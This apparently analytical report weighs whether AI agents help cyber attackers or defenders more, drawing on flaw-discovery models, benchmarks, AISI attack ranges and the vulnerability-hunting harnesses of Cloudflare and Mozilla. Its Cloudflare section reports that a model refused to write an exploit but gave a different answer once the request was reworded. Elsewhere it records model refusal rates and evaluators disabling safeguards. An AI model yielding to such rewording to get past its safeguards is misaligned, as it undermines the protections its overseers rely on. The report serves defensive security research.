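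If defenders close every flaw they find in time, attackers have the most usable flaws when each side finds half of them, and none when both sides find them all. If defenders close only 60 per cent of the flaws they find in time, attackers still have 40 usable flaws out of 100 when both sides find them all. If *p* is the share of found flaws that defenders close in time, the number of usable flaws peaks when each side finds a share of 1/(2*p*). When *p* is a half or less, the number keeps rising until both sides find every flaw, so equal improvements never help defenders.

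Even past the peak, defenders may be worse off than when they started. If each side starts by finding a share *s* of the flaws, perfect search on both sides leaves fewer usable flaws than before only if *p* is greater than 1/(1 + *s*). Repair therefore has to be most reliable for software that nobody has examined much. If each side starts by finding 20 per cent of flaws, defenders have to close more than 83 per cent of flaws in time, and if each starts at 5 per cent, they have to close more than 95 per cent.

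The formula may also understate the risk to defenders. Chauvin's *Vulnerabilities and exploits* points out that attackers can work backwards from a published patch to the flaw, then use it on any machine without the patch. If attackers learn of every flaw that defenders find, the number of usable flaws becomes *N* × [*a*(1 − *d*) + *d*(1 − *p*)]. Suppose *p* = 0.6 and attackers find 20 of 100 flaws themselves. There are 24 usable flaws if defenders also find 20, and 36 if they find 80. With *p* = 0.9, the same improvement cuts the number from 18 to 12. This is the worst case, since attackers don't study every patch, but it shows how better searching by defenders can hurt people who install patches late.

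This kind of reasoning also assumes that defenders invest more as attackers get stronger, but Murphy and Stone say trailing-edge organisations fail to do so. A single value of *p* cannot describe both a browser that updates itself overnight and a hospital that takes more than a year to update.

Vendors can fall behind too. In *Vulnerability Finding*, Shostack charted the figures Anthropic published for Project Glasswing, from 23,019 finds to 88 published advisories. The 1,006 flaws still without a patch and the amount of human work involved stood out to him.

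Attackers also need an exploit for each flaw they want to use. Chauvin notes that about 4,000 of the flaws published in 2025 had a "critical" rating, while the American cybersecurity agency CISA added only about 240 to its list of flaws known to be exploited. He attributes most of the gap to attackers' lack of time. This may also explain Mosk's finding that extra disclosures by the firms in Glasswing did not lead to extra attacks. If agents can write exploits with little effort, attackers will use more of the flaws that defenders leave open.

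### Are there few enough flaws to run out?

Defenders benefit from the later part of the curve only if they can find most of the flaws. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, believes they can. According to Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered*, a scan with Anthropic's Opus 4.6 led to fixes for 22 security bugs, and an early version of Claude Mythos Preview then identified 271 vulnerabilities, which Mozilla fixed in Firefox 150 in April 2026. The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic’s Mythos* quotes Firefox's chief technology officer, Bobby Holley, as calling the defects "finite" and saying defenders could "finally find them all". In *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox* (2026), the security writer Bruce Schneier agreed that the technology favours defenders, provided they can get patches to users quickly, which corresponds to a high *p* in the illustration.

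Chauvin guesses that Mythos, together with earlier models and tools, found 70 to 80 per cent of the severe flaws in the code it reviewed. He argues that most flaws are easy to spot for anyone who reads the right code, and that nobody had checked most of this code for flaws before. He makes exceptions for some memory errors, for bugs that depend on exact timing, and for weaknesses in cryptographic protocols. If he is right, no later model will find as many old flaws as Mythos did.

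Firefox doesn't fit this argument well, because Opus 4.6 had already scanned it and the next model still found twelve times as many flaws. The comparison is rough, since the second scan may have been much larger, but the result is what we would expect if Withers is right that each new model will keep finding flaws its predecessors missed.

The number of bugs in a program can be finite and still very large. Freedom to Tinker (2004), a computer security blog, gives a rule of thumb of one serious security bug for every 3,000 lines of typical industrial code. At that rate, a program of 30 million lines would have 10,000 serious security bugs, and fixing 271 would make little difference.

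Eric Rescorla fitted reports of flaws to a standard model of software reliability. He argued that attackers were unlikely to find the same flaws as defenders, so finding and patching flaws did little to deprive attackers of them. Ozment (2005), in *The Likelihood of Vulnerability Rediscovery and the Social Utility of Vulnerability Hunting*, tested this on the OpenBSD operating system and saw signs that its flaws were running out. A larger data set later showed that the decline had started later and was slower than he first thought. However, *Software Security Economics*, a 2012 study of three software systems, found no evidence that the rate of fixes falls over time. All of these results depend on how hard people were looking, so they are a weak guide to what agents will find.

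Cloud Security Alliance's *Core Collapse* (2026) raises the separate problem that a break-in can follow many different sequences of steps, so defenders have to account for far more combinations than there are flaws. Closing one flaw blocks every route that depends on it, which makes the problem smaller than the number of combinations suggests. Some routes need no flaw, such as logging in with a stolen password, so counting flaws misses them. Chauvin expects break-ins by agents on live networks to remain a serious problem long after flaws become scarce.

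Researchers could test whether flaws run out by giving an old version of a program to successive models, each with the same budget, and fixing the flaws each one finds before the next begins. If each model finds fewer severe flaws than the last, the supply is running low. If the number stays level or rises, Withers has the better argument.

### How often two searchers find the same flaw

Rediscovery means that two parties find the same flaw independently. The Heartbleed flaw was in the OpenSSL library for years before two teams found it within days of each other. In *Taking Stock*, Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017) tried to measure how common rediscovery is by collecting 2,679 flaws, nearly all of high or critical severity, and counting those that at least two parties had reported. They also cite earlier estimates by Ozment, by Finifter, Akhawe and Wagner, by the bug bounty company HackerOne,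 and by Ablon and Bogart.

| Estimate | What it covers | Share found again |
|---|---|---|
| Ozment | Microsoft security bulletins, 2002–2004 | Just under 8% |
| Finifter and colleagues | Chrome | 4.6% |
| HackerOne | A simulation of new and mature software | 9% for new, under 1% for mature |
| Ablon and Bogart | A small private set of zero-days, over one year | 5.76% |
| Herr and colleagues | Chrome, Firefox, Android and OpenSSL | 12.7% overall |

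Herr and colleagues found rediscovery rates of 10.8 per cent for Chrome, 14.0 per cent for Firefox and 21.9 per cent for Android. The rate for OpenSSL was 3.5 per cent, but it is based on two duplicates among 57 flaws and excludes Heartbleed because of poor records. For Chrome and Android, more than 60 per cent of rediscoveries came within a month of the first report. All these rates are probably too low, because people have little reason to report a flaw once a patch is out.

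Attackers want to know how many of their secret flaws someone else will expose, and Ablon and Bogart's figure comes closest to measuring this. At about 6 per cent a year, an attacker with 100 zero-days would lose about six in a year. That rate puts human searchers near the beginning of Garfinkel and Dafoe's curve, where equal improvement by both sides helps attackers.

Agents seem to produce many more duplicate bug reports. In *Significant raise of reports*, the Linux developer wtarreau (2026) wrote that the kernel's security list had gone from two or three reports a week to between five and ten a day, most of them now correct. He said duplicates, which had never happened before, were arriving daily. Slashdot's *Linus Torvalds* reported that by May the head of Linux development was complaining that people were finding the same things with the same tools, and that new kernel documentation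 said several researchers often found such bugs on the same day. Neither developer gave a duplicate rate that can be compared with the older rates.

Overlap of this kind helps defenders. In the illustration, *d* is replaced by *c*, the chance that defenders have found a flaw given that attackers have. If each side finds half of 100 flaws and defenders close all they find, independent searches (*c* = 0.5) leave attackers with 25 usable flaws. If *c* is 0.8, only 10 are left. Garfinkel and Dafoe noted that automation might increase overlap enough to cancel the attackers' early gains. But if other people can find a bug on the same day, attackers can too, so defenders have less time to fix it. The Linux kernel developers' documentation now requires people to report AI-found bugs in public, according to Tom's Hardware's *Linus Torvalds says AI bug reports have made the Linux security mailing*.

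Attackers can also avoid the places where defenders look. Chauvin says they already do this with fuzzing, an older technique that feeds a program large amounts of random or malformed input to make it crash. Google's OSS-Fuzz service publishes reports on which code it has tested, and attackers concentrate on the rest. If similar avoidance lowered *c* to 0.3, attackers in the example would have 35 usable flaws instead of 25.

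Duplicates can also help estimate how many flaws there are. Suppose two independent searches find 50 flaws each, and 10 are the same. The second search found a fifth of the flaws that the first one found, so it probably found about a fifth of all the flaws. If 50 is a fifth of the total, there are about 250. But if the searchers used the same model, they would share many finds even in software with thousands of flaws left. The duplicates on the kernel list could therefore mean that bugs are getting scarce, or only that everyone is using the same tools.

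Researchers could measure the overlap that matters by taking zero-days that attackers have used and running defenders' agents on the code as it was before each flaw became public. The share of these flaws that the agents find is an estimate of *c*. The agents would have to use models trained before the flaws became public, since a later model's training data might include them.

### Do new flaws arrive faster than old ones leave?

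Garfinkel and Dafoe's formula covers a period in which nobody adds flaws, but software keeps changing. Murphy and Stone note that new features, vendors' changes and even security fixes can introduce flaws. Fixes may be the smallest of these problems, since *Software Security Economics* found that developers had to fix most flaws only once. The larger worry is that AI-written code will add flaws faster than agents can remove them.

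Geer (2017) suggests borrowing three terms from the study of disease. Incidence is the number of new flaws in a given time, duration is how long each one lasts, and prevalence is how many exist at once. When the total is steady:

prevalence = incidence × duration

Rescorla's *Is Finding Security Holes a Good Idea* cites an average lifetime of 1.8 years for bugs of all kinds in the Linux and BSD kernels. If developers add 100 flaws a year and each lasts that long, there are 180 at any time. Suppose agents cut the lifetime to three months while AI-written code doubles the number of new flaws to 200 a year. The total falls to 50. New flaws would have to arrive at more than seven times the original rate to cancel out the gain.

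In this version flaws never run out, but they can become scarce. Agents can also check code before release. Chauvin expects this to have a larger effect than searching old software, because a flaw that never ships can't be exploited and needs no patch.

Version histories could settle much of this, because they usually show when each faulty line entered the code. Researchers could compare how many flaws enter and leave the code each month, and separate AI-written code from the rest. They could start with Firefox, where Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in April 2026, about as many as in the previous 14 months, according to CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes*. If most of those bugs were old, the monthly number should fall as the backlog clears, even if Mozilla keeps searching just as hard. If the number stays high and the flaws are recent, new code is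 adding flaws as fast as Mozilla can fix them.

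## Testing whether agents attack or defend better

Counts of flaws are only indirect evidence of how much agents help each side, because the counts also depend on how much new code people write and how hard they look for flaws. A more direct method is to give agents both attacking and defending tasks and compare how well they do. Most tests so far have included only attacking tasks.

The security company Irregular worked with OpenAI to test GPT-6 Astra on three sets of offensive challenges. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that on the set with the largest improvement, the model solved 86 of 226 challenges, compared with 34 for the older GPT-5.6 Sol. That is a big gain for attackers, but the tests did not measure whether defenders gained more or less from the same model.

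### What a fair comparison needs

Attack is easier to score than defence. In a "capture the flag" exercise, the organisers hide a string of text in a system, and an agent that returns the text has almost certainly broken in. A defender succeeds when nothing bad happens and everything else keeps working, which takes many more checks to confirm. Tests that cover repair, such as DARPA's automated patching contest, usually leave out attack. Zhang, Ji and colleagues (2025) point out in *BountyBench* that a test of one side can't show whether the other has also improved.

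A fair comparison gives both sides the same systems, the same model, and the same budget and time. Otherwise, a difference in results might come from an easier target or a better model. Access should differ, though, because defenders normally have administrators' rights and attackers don't. Giving both sides the same access would remove one of the defender's real advantages.

Success rates also need to come with costs. Murphy and Stone describe the offence-defence balance as a comparison of what each side has to invest to win, and the nearest equivalent in a test is:

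cost per success = total cost of all attempts ÷ number of successes

Suppose an attacking agent succeeds 20 per cent of the time at $10 an attempt, and a defending agent succeeds 60 per cent of the time at $90. The defender succeeds three times as often, but each success costs $150, compared with $50 for the attacker.

Finally, the attacker needs an opponent. A defended range is a simulated network where something actively detects and responds to intruders, so an agent that attracts too much attention can lose its access. Without a defender, the agent can try everything it knows without that risk.

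### Finding, exploiting and fixing the same flaws

Zhang and colleagues built BountyBench from 25 open-source systems containing 40 known flaws, for which companies had paid rewards of $10 to $30,485. Each flaw has three tasks. In a Detect task, the agent gets the code and a running copy of the system and has to find a flaw with no hint of where it is. In an Exploit task, it gets a description of the flaw and has to write a working exploit. In a Patch task, it gets the description and has to repair the code.

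One of the flaws was in Lunary, a platform for AI developers. Users could delete other organisations' projects because the code didn't check whether they had permission. One agent fixed this by adding a condition that the project must belong to the user's own organisation.

An exploit counts only if it works on the flawed version of the software and fails on the repaired one, which shows that it used that flaw. A patch counts only if it stops the researchers' own exploit and the software still passes tests of its normal functions.

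The researchers tested eight agents in 2025, giving each up to three attempts per task. The table shows four of the agents. The cost per success is an agent's total cost across all 40 tasks of one kind, divided by its number of successes.

| Model and harness | Exploit: success rate | Exploit: cost per success | Patch: success rate | Patch: cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3, OpenAI's coding harness | 47.5% | $1.79 | 90% | $1.25 |
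| o3, researchers' harness | 37.5% | $13.07 | 35% | $21.29 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic's coding harness | 57.5% | $1.74 | 87.5% | $2.34 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, researchers' harness | 67.5% | $2.33 | 60% | $2.75 |

Both models patched far more flaws than they exploited in the companies' own coding harnesses, but did about equally well at both tasks in the researchers' simpler harness. Most of the apparent advantage for defence therefore came from the harness rather than the model. Zhang and colleagues suggest that tools for reading and editing files help more with repairs than with exploits. Safeguards may also have played a part, since o3 refused 14.1 per cent of the time in OpenAI's harness but only 0.37 per cent in the researchers'. If it mostly refused to write exploits, some of the gap came from those refusals rather than a lack of ability.

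In Anthropic's harness, the agent patched flaws much more reliably than it exploited them, but each working patch cost about a third more than each working exploit. Comparing success rates alone would miss offence's advantage on cost.

Finding flaws was much harder than exploiting or patching them. The best agent, o3 in OpenAI's harness, succeeded in 12.5 per cent of Detect tasks, at about $25 per success. None of the other seven got above 5 per cent. Both sides have to find a flaw before they can exploit or patch it, so for unknown flaws this cost would have been far larger than the difference in cost between exploiting and patching. Telling agents the general type of weakness raised the rewards attached to the flaws they found from $9,700 to $18,705.

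These models are now old, and Claude Mythos Preview's results on Firefox suggest that agents have since become much better at finding flaws. The design is still useful because anyone can run new models through all three tasks and see which score rises fastest. But the tasks don't pit attackers against defenders. Nobody tries to stop the exploit, a patch counts even though nobody has installed it, and a patch that blocks the researchers' one exploit may not block other ways to attack.

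### A contest between attacking and defending agents

*Cybersecurity AI* (Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, October 2025) tested agents that attacked and defended at the same time. The experiment used a game on Hack The Box, a training platform for hackers, which gives two teams identical vulnerable Linux machines. Each team had one agent to defend its own machine and another to break into its opponent's. All the agents used the same model, Claude Sonnet 4, and each match lasted 15 minutes. The defending agent had an administrator's password, while the attacking agent had only its target's network address.

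The 23 matches, or "battlegrounds", gave 46 attempts at attack and 46 at defence. Which side did better depended on what counted as defence.

| Outcome | Successes out of 46 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker gains initial access | 13 | 28.3% |
| Defender patches at least one flaw | 25 | 54.3% |
| Defender patches and keeps services fully available | 11 | 23.9% |
| Defender patches, keeps services available and stops every intrusion | 7 | 15.2% |

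Defenders' patches succeeded about twice as often as attacks. If there were no real difference, a gap that large would arise by chance only about 2 per cent of the time (p = 0.0193). The gap disappeared once defenders also had to keep their services running. They often changed settings unrelated to the flaw, such as those for remote login, and lost points when something stopped working. Under the strictest definition of successful defence, attackers were 13 percentage points ahead, but with so few matches this could easily have been chance (p = 0.21).

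Balassone and colleagues describe the stricter comparisons as near-parity, but the data can't show that. For the strictest one, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from attackers being about 4 points behind to about 30 points ahead, which is consistent with either equal ability or a large advantage for offence.

The first comparison is also less certain than it looks, because the statistical test treats all 46 results as independent. Balassone and colleagues call this a conservative choice, but the two teams in a match worked on copies of the same machine, so if one team found it easy to patch, the other probably did too. The results therefore contain less information than 46 independent trials would, and the p-value may be too low.

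The strictest definition, however, undercounts defence. Attackers got into 13 of the 46 machines and failed to get into the other 33, or 72 per cent. An owner who only wanted to keep intruders out would count all 33 as successes. But many of these had little to do with the defending agent, since some attackers ran out of time or ability. Only one attacker in the experiment gained full control of a machine, and 12 of the 23 matches were draws.

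The agents were not fully autonomous either. People had to step in when attacking agents struggled to set up a connection or defending agents worked on the wrong thing. The whole experiment cost $194.21, but the published figures combine each team's attacking and defending agents, so they don't give a cost per success for each side.

Balassone and Mayoral-Vilches list an affiliation with Alias Robotics, which developed CAI, the harness used in the experiment. The paper ends by urging defenders to adopt such tools and recommends CAI by name. Their affiliation gives them an interest in showing that defending agents work, although they also report the stricter measures on which those agents did badly.

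Despite its flaws, the contest meets most of the conditions for a fair comparison, including a live opponent. It is some evidence against the view that AI inevitably favours attackers, at least for early 2025 models in very short fights. Other researchers can't repeat it in the same game, because Hack The Box closed the game in June 2025.

### Long attacks on undefended networks

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, runs tests that last much longer than 15 minutes but cover only attack. Its best-known range, "The Last Ones", simulates a break-in at a company. The agent must explore the network, collect passwords and move between machines to steal data from a protected internal database. AISI divides the attack into 32 steps and estimates that a human would need 20 hours to complete it. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes the harness as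 standard and simple, with a budget of up to 100 million tokens (the chunks of text that a model reads and writes).

AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (April 2026) reports that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack. It succeeded in 3 of 10 runs and completed an average of 22 steps, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 followed within weeks. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 initially succeeded in 2 of 10 runs, and AISI later reported 3 of 10.

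AISI then tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which finished 6 of 10 runs. With only ten runs each, two equally good versions could differ by at least that much about a quarter of the time. A second range, "Cooling Tower", which involves an attack on industrial equipment, gives better evidence that the newer version had improved. The earlier version never completed it, but the newer one did in 3 of 10 runs.

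None of these networks had active defenders or defensive tools, and the agents faced no penalty for triggering alerts. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access to them, but could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones. Good defences could make a large difference. Hugging Face noticed its intruder almost at once because the agent was so noisy, but that noise would have had no consequences on AISI's ranges.

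### A hardened network

AISI has since built harder ranges, and its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, gives the results for the hardest so far. Zero Energy simulates a company that does sensitive research. The company has separate systems for office work, management and research, a dedicated workstation for administrators, and endpoint protection, software that watches each machine for malicious activity. The agent has to gain administrative control of the research systems. AISI planted a route for the agent to find in the earlier ranges, but not in this one.

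GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 it completed, Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. AISI had spent five months building the range and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

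The attacks were cheap. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that the median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Few tests give such clear figures for the cost of an attack, but there is no matching figure for the cost of stopping one.

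Several things made the test easier than AISI intended. An error in the router's settings let the agents reach internal services from the start, although they still had no passwords. One set of Windows protections was off because it didn't work well in the simulation, and the machines lacked the latest patches. AISI had also disabled the models' safeguards. The results therefore show what the models can do from inside a network, not what a member of the public could do with them from outside.

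The biggest omission is that nobody responded to the attack. Endpoint protection ran automatically, but no security team or defending agent investigated its alerts or shut the intruder out. The Zero Energy range was therefore hardened but not fully defended. A median run of over 15 hours would give a security team most of a day to notice the attack, but the fastest run would fit into a single night, when a small organisation may have nobody watching.

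Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre similarly says in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* that the results don't prove that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation, or that a model could evade a capable security team. But he also thinks the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones. The results should therefore worry a clinic with no security team more than a bank with security staff on duty all night.

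AISI plans to test agents that start outside the network separately from those that start inside, which would show how much the router error helped. Adding a defender would reveal more about the balance between attack and defence. It would also make the range useful for measuring attack again, since a test that a model passes every time cannot show whether the next model is better.

### The trend in task length

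AISI also estimates the longest cyber tasks that models can complete reliably, measuring length by the time a human expert would need. Each task involves finding and exploiting a weakness in a small, self-contained system. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* estimates that Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80 per cent of the time at tasks that take an expert 16 minutes.

In November 2025, AISI estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, or growing about 2.8-fold a year. By February 2026, its estimate of the doubling time was 4.7 months, or nearly sixfold growth a year. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did much better than either estimate predicted, though AISI couldn't tell whether they marked the start of a faster trend.

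The rapid growth doesn't depend on any single model, since leaving any one out moves the February estimate only to between 4.1 and 5.0 months. AISI also calculates a similar figure, 4.2 months, from tests of general software work by METR, a research non-profit. The ability of the best models is much less certain. Only six tasks take an expert eight hours or more, and the longest takes 12. Mythos Preview completed all six every time, so the tasks were too short to show its limit. AISI timed human experts on just over a third of the tasks and relied on estimates for the rest.

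AISI also limits models to 2.5 million tokens per task so that it can compare them over time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy used 73.1 million tokens, about 29 times that limit. The trend therefore understates what an attacker with a moderate budget can do.

These figures also leave out defence, so they don't show whether agents are improving just as quickly at investigating alerts, repairing software or removing intruders. If agents are, the balance could stay the same or even shift towards defenders, despite the steep curve. The figures can't be converted directly into harm either. An agent that can work for twice as long doesn't necessarily break into twice as many networks, particularly if a defender would have caught it in the first hour.

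### Measuring the balance outside the laboratory

Good measurements are scarce beyond these tests too. The National Academies' *Implications of AI for Cybersecurity* (June 2026) concludes that there are no widely accepted frameworks for evaluating how well AI systems attack or defend, or for tracking how those abilities change. The questions it was meant to answer included which metrics could track either side's advantage, "given the current lack of reliable metrics for cybersecurity". It is a rapid expert consultation and contains no formal findings.

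The National Academies nevertheless expect attackers to gain in the near term, because their work is easier to compress into fewer steps, and think defenders could gain later. In an Institute for Security and Technology survey, reported by the trade publication Cybersecurity Dive, 57 per cent of experts said AI was helping attackers more than defenders in the near term. But more than eight in ten said AI would very likely improve every defensive ability they were asked about. These are informed opinions, and nobody can tell whether they are right without measurements.

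One useful measurement would be each machine's exposure window, the time from a flaw's first exploitation until the machine is patched. Aspen Digital's *beyond model restrictions* cites the Zero Day Clock, an online dashboard, which puts the average gap between a flaw's disclosure and its first exploitation at less than a day. This average covers only the small minority of flaws that are exploited, and it doesn't show when each machine gets its patch.

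An average across all machines can also hide a large rise in the number exposed. Suppose an organisation has 1,000 machines and patches 900 of them three days after a flaw becomes public, but takes 200 days to patch the other 100. If attackers need 21 days to write an exploit, only the slow machines are exposed, for 179 days each. If agents cut this to one day, the slow machines are exposed for 199 days each and the other 900 for two days each. Average exposure rises by only about a fifth, from 17.9 to 21.7 days per machine, but the share of machines exposed at some point rises from 10 to 100 per cent. Researchers should therefore report both average exposure and the share of machines exposed, with separate results for fast and slow patchers.

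Another useful measurement is the share of exploited flaws that attackers used before anyone disclosed them:

share exploited before disclosure = flaws exploited before disclosure ÷ all flaws known to be exploited

This share should rise if attackers' agents find flaws faster than defenders' agents do. But it can fall even when defenders are worse off. If attackers exploit 40 flaws before disclosure and 160 afterwards, the share is 20 per cent. If they get better at using published flaws and exploit 360 afterwards, it drops to 10 per cent. Studies therefore have to report the raw numbers alongside the share, as Mosk's study of Project Glasswing did. Better detection can also raise the share without any change in what attackers do, because defenders will record more of the attacks that happen before disclosure.

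Cost per prevented intrusion would be closest to the definition of the balance:

cost per prevented intrusion = extra cost of the defence ÷ (intrusions without it − intrusions with it)

The cost should include false alarms and broken services as well as computing, since the contest on Hack The Box showed how much these can matter. The number of intrusions without the defence is harder to find, because an organisation that uses the defence can't observe what would have happened otherwise. On a range, researchers can run the same attacks with and without a defending agent. If 60 of 100 attacks succeed without the agent and 20 succeed with it, the agent prevents 40 intrusions. If the defence costs $8,000, that is $200 per prevented intrusion.

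Outside a cyber range, the cost per intrusion stopped is misleading unless the number of attacks stays the same. Suppose a company spends $50,000 a year on defending agents and they stop ten intrusions, at $5,000 each. If attackers then try ten times as often and the agents stop 100 for the same annual spending, the cost falls to $500 each. The defence looks like better value, but the company is under heavier attack and probably suffers more successful break-ins.

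Evaluators should report the cost to the attacker alongside it. Suppose a run against Zero Energy costs $168 and always succeeds. If a defender stopped three quarters of the runs, and failed runs cost as much as successful ones, each success would cost $672. That may still be cheap for a criminal who expects a large ransom, so the value of the target also matters, as it did in Slayton's analysis of Stuxnet.

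Researchers could also use a defended range to test whether equal progress favours one side, a question that comes from Garfinkel and Dafoe's model. They would test an older and a newer AI model, using each to attack and to defend. The success rates in this table are invented.

| Intrusions that succeed | Older defending agent | Newer defending agent |
|---|---|---|
| Older attacking agent | 40% | 20% |
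| Newer attacking agent | 70% | 30% |

With these figures, the share of intrusions that succeed would fall from 40 to 30 per cent if both sides upgraded their agents. It would rise to 70 per cent for an organisation that kept its older agent while attackers upgraded. For an organisation that upgraded first, it would be 20 per cent until attackers caught up. They might do so quickly, since AISI found in 2025 that open-weight models were six to ten months behind the best models on its cyber tests, and it found a smaller gap in later tests.

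## How agents find and repair flaws

Defenders who get a better model first still have to turn its findings into repaired software. Most of that work happens in the harness. Cloudflare, whose network sits in front of millions of websites and other online services, built a harness around Claude Mythos Preview and ran it on more than fifty of its own repositories, the collections of files that developers build programs from. Cloudflare's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes the harness's eight stages.

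A real flaw in Plexus-utils, a library that many Java developers' tools depend on, helps to show what the stages do. Among other things, the library unpacks archives such as zip files, and until 2016 it didn't check where the files in an archive would end up. Anyone who supplied an archive could name a file so that the library wrote it outside the destination folder, perhaps over something important. *P2Patch* (Iranmanesh, Moradi Sabet and colleagues, 2026) describes how the library's developers repaired this in two attempts, more than nine years apart. Suppose Cloudflare's harness had examined the library before the first attempt.

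### Searching the code

In the Recon stage, an agent reads the repository from the top down, using subagents for different parts. It writes a guide to how the software is built, where outside data comes in and which parts trust each other. For plexus-utils, the guide should mention that archives may come from strangers. The agent then lists search tasks. Attackers can do this equally well with open-source code such as plexus-utils, but not with a company's private code, and they can't ask the engineers whether the guide is right.

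In the Hunt stage, about fifty agents work at once. Each looks for one kind of attack in one area, such as misleading file names in the code that unpacks archives. Each agent can compile and run test code in its own folder. To check the suspected flaw in plexus-utils, an agent would build the library, unpack a specially made archive and see where the file landed. If the file stayed in the right folder, the agent would revise its theory and try again.

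Cloudflare first tried telling a single coding agent to find the flaws in a whole repository. A single agent follows one idea at a time, and its context window fills up long before it has examined everything. Cloudflare estimates that one session on a repository of 100,000 lines usefully covers perhaps 0.1 per cent of what an attacker could target.

In the Gapfill stage, the agents hunting for flaws list the areas they only skimmed, and the harness sends agents back to those areas. This counteracts the model's tendency to drift towards kinds of attack that have already worked. Attackers can also split up a search among agents, but they have less need to be thorough because one good flaw may be enough.

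In Cloudflare's harness, other leading models found many of the same flaws but tended to stop after describing them. Mythos Preview could go on to write a working exploit, or combine several minor flaws into one serious attack. This ability can help defenders decide which minor flaws to fix first, but it can also help attackers. The model once confirmed several serious memory errors but refused to write a demonstration exploit, then gave a different answer when Cloudflare reworded the request.

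### Deciding which findings matter

A model asked to find flaws will report some, whether or not the code has any. Cloudflare says that vague findings, full of words like "possibly", vastly outnumber solid ones. An attacker can ignore any finding that doesn't quickly lead to a working exploit. A defender who does the same might leave a real flaw in place, but checking thousands of doubtful findings takes time away from repairs.

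In the Validate stage, a second agent therefore rereads the code and tries to refute each finding. It has a different prompt and cannot report flaws of its own. In the archive example, it might look for code elsewhere that already rejects misleading file names. Cloudflare says this catches a meaningful fraction of the errors that hunters miss when they review their own work. It doesn't give the fraction or say how often the second agent rejects real flaws, so its account is useful engineering advice but doesn't show how accurate the method is.

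The Dedupe stage merges findings that have the same root cause. If three hunters reached the unsafe unpacking code by different routes, the engineers would get one record instead of three.

Cloudflare considers the next stage, Trace, the most important. When a shared library has a flaw, the harness starts an agent for each repository that uses the library to work out whether outside data can reach the flaw. A program that unpacks only its own maker's archives would be in little danger from the plexus-utils flaw, while a website that unpacks customers' uploads would need an urgent fix. The defender has a large advantage here because it can search all its private code for uses of the library. An outsider has to guess which services use it, although one correct guess may be enough.

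The last two stages are Feedback and Report. Feedback turns flaws that outsiders can reach into new Hunt tasks in the programs that expose them. In the Report stage, an agent writes up each result in a fixed format that other software can read.

Cloudflare also let the model write patches, and a few of them fixed the original flaw but broke something else the code depended on. Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Oracle's Gambit* that a defender has to build, test and ship a patch, while an attacker needs only a working exploit. But defenders have the right to change the program, and they usually have tests of what it should do and colleagues who know why it works as it does.

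### Mozilla's repairs to Firefox

Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) describes how Mozilla used AI models to find bugs and managed their repair. In its earlier experiments, models such as GPT-4 and Claude Sonnet 3.5 produced too many false findings to be practical. Mozilla got much better results from a harness that let the model write and run test cases. Each agent searched one file on its own temporary virtual machine, and the rest of the system removed duplicates and tracked each bug until a fix shipped. Mozilla first used this system with Claude Opus 4.6, so it could switch to Mythos Preview easily.

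The repairs still took a lot of human work. More than 100 people contributed code, and others sorted the reports, tested the fixes and managed the releases. Of the 271 bugs that Mythos Preview found for Firefox 150, Mozilla rated 180 as high severity, 80 as moderate and 11 as low. A high rating means that normal behaviour, such as visiting a web page, can trigger the bug.

An attacker couldn't necessarily have used each of the 180 flaws to take over a computer. Mozilla generally doesn't write exploits to check whether a bug is usable. It assumes that certain kinds of crash could be exploitable with enough effort, which saves time for finding and fixing more bugs. Firefox also runs each website's code in a sandbox, so an attacker usually needs several flaws to do serious harm. The logs showed that the model tried many times to escape the sandbox by a method that human researchers had used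 before. These attempts failed because Mozilla had already changed the browser's design to block that method.

Mythos Preview found most, but not all, of the 423 security bugs that Mozilla fixed that April. Outsiders reported 41. Besides the 271, Mozilla's staff found another 111, about a third of them with Mythos Preview, a third with other models and a third with techniques such as fuzzing. Mozilla's own AI searches therefore found about four in five of the total. Mozilla says it hasn't yet found all the hidden bugs in Firefox, though Holley is optimistic that defenders can. Mozilla plans to have the system scan each change as developers add it to the code.

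### Finding and patching without human help

DARPA, the American military's research agency, tested whether software could both find and repair flaws. In the final of its AI Cyber Challenge in August 2025, systems from seven teams ran for about 143 hours without human intervention and searched 54 million lines of real open-source code in which the organisers had planted flaws.

DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) reports that the seven finalists' systems together found 54 of the 63 planted flaws (86 per cent) and patched 43 (68 per cent). No single system did this well. Both shares were much higher than in the semifinal a year earlier, when the teams found 37 per cent and patched 25 per cent. DARPA originally gave the shares for the final as 77 and 61 per cent because it thought there were 70 planted flaws.

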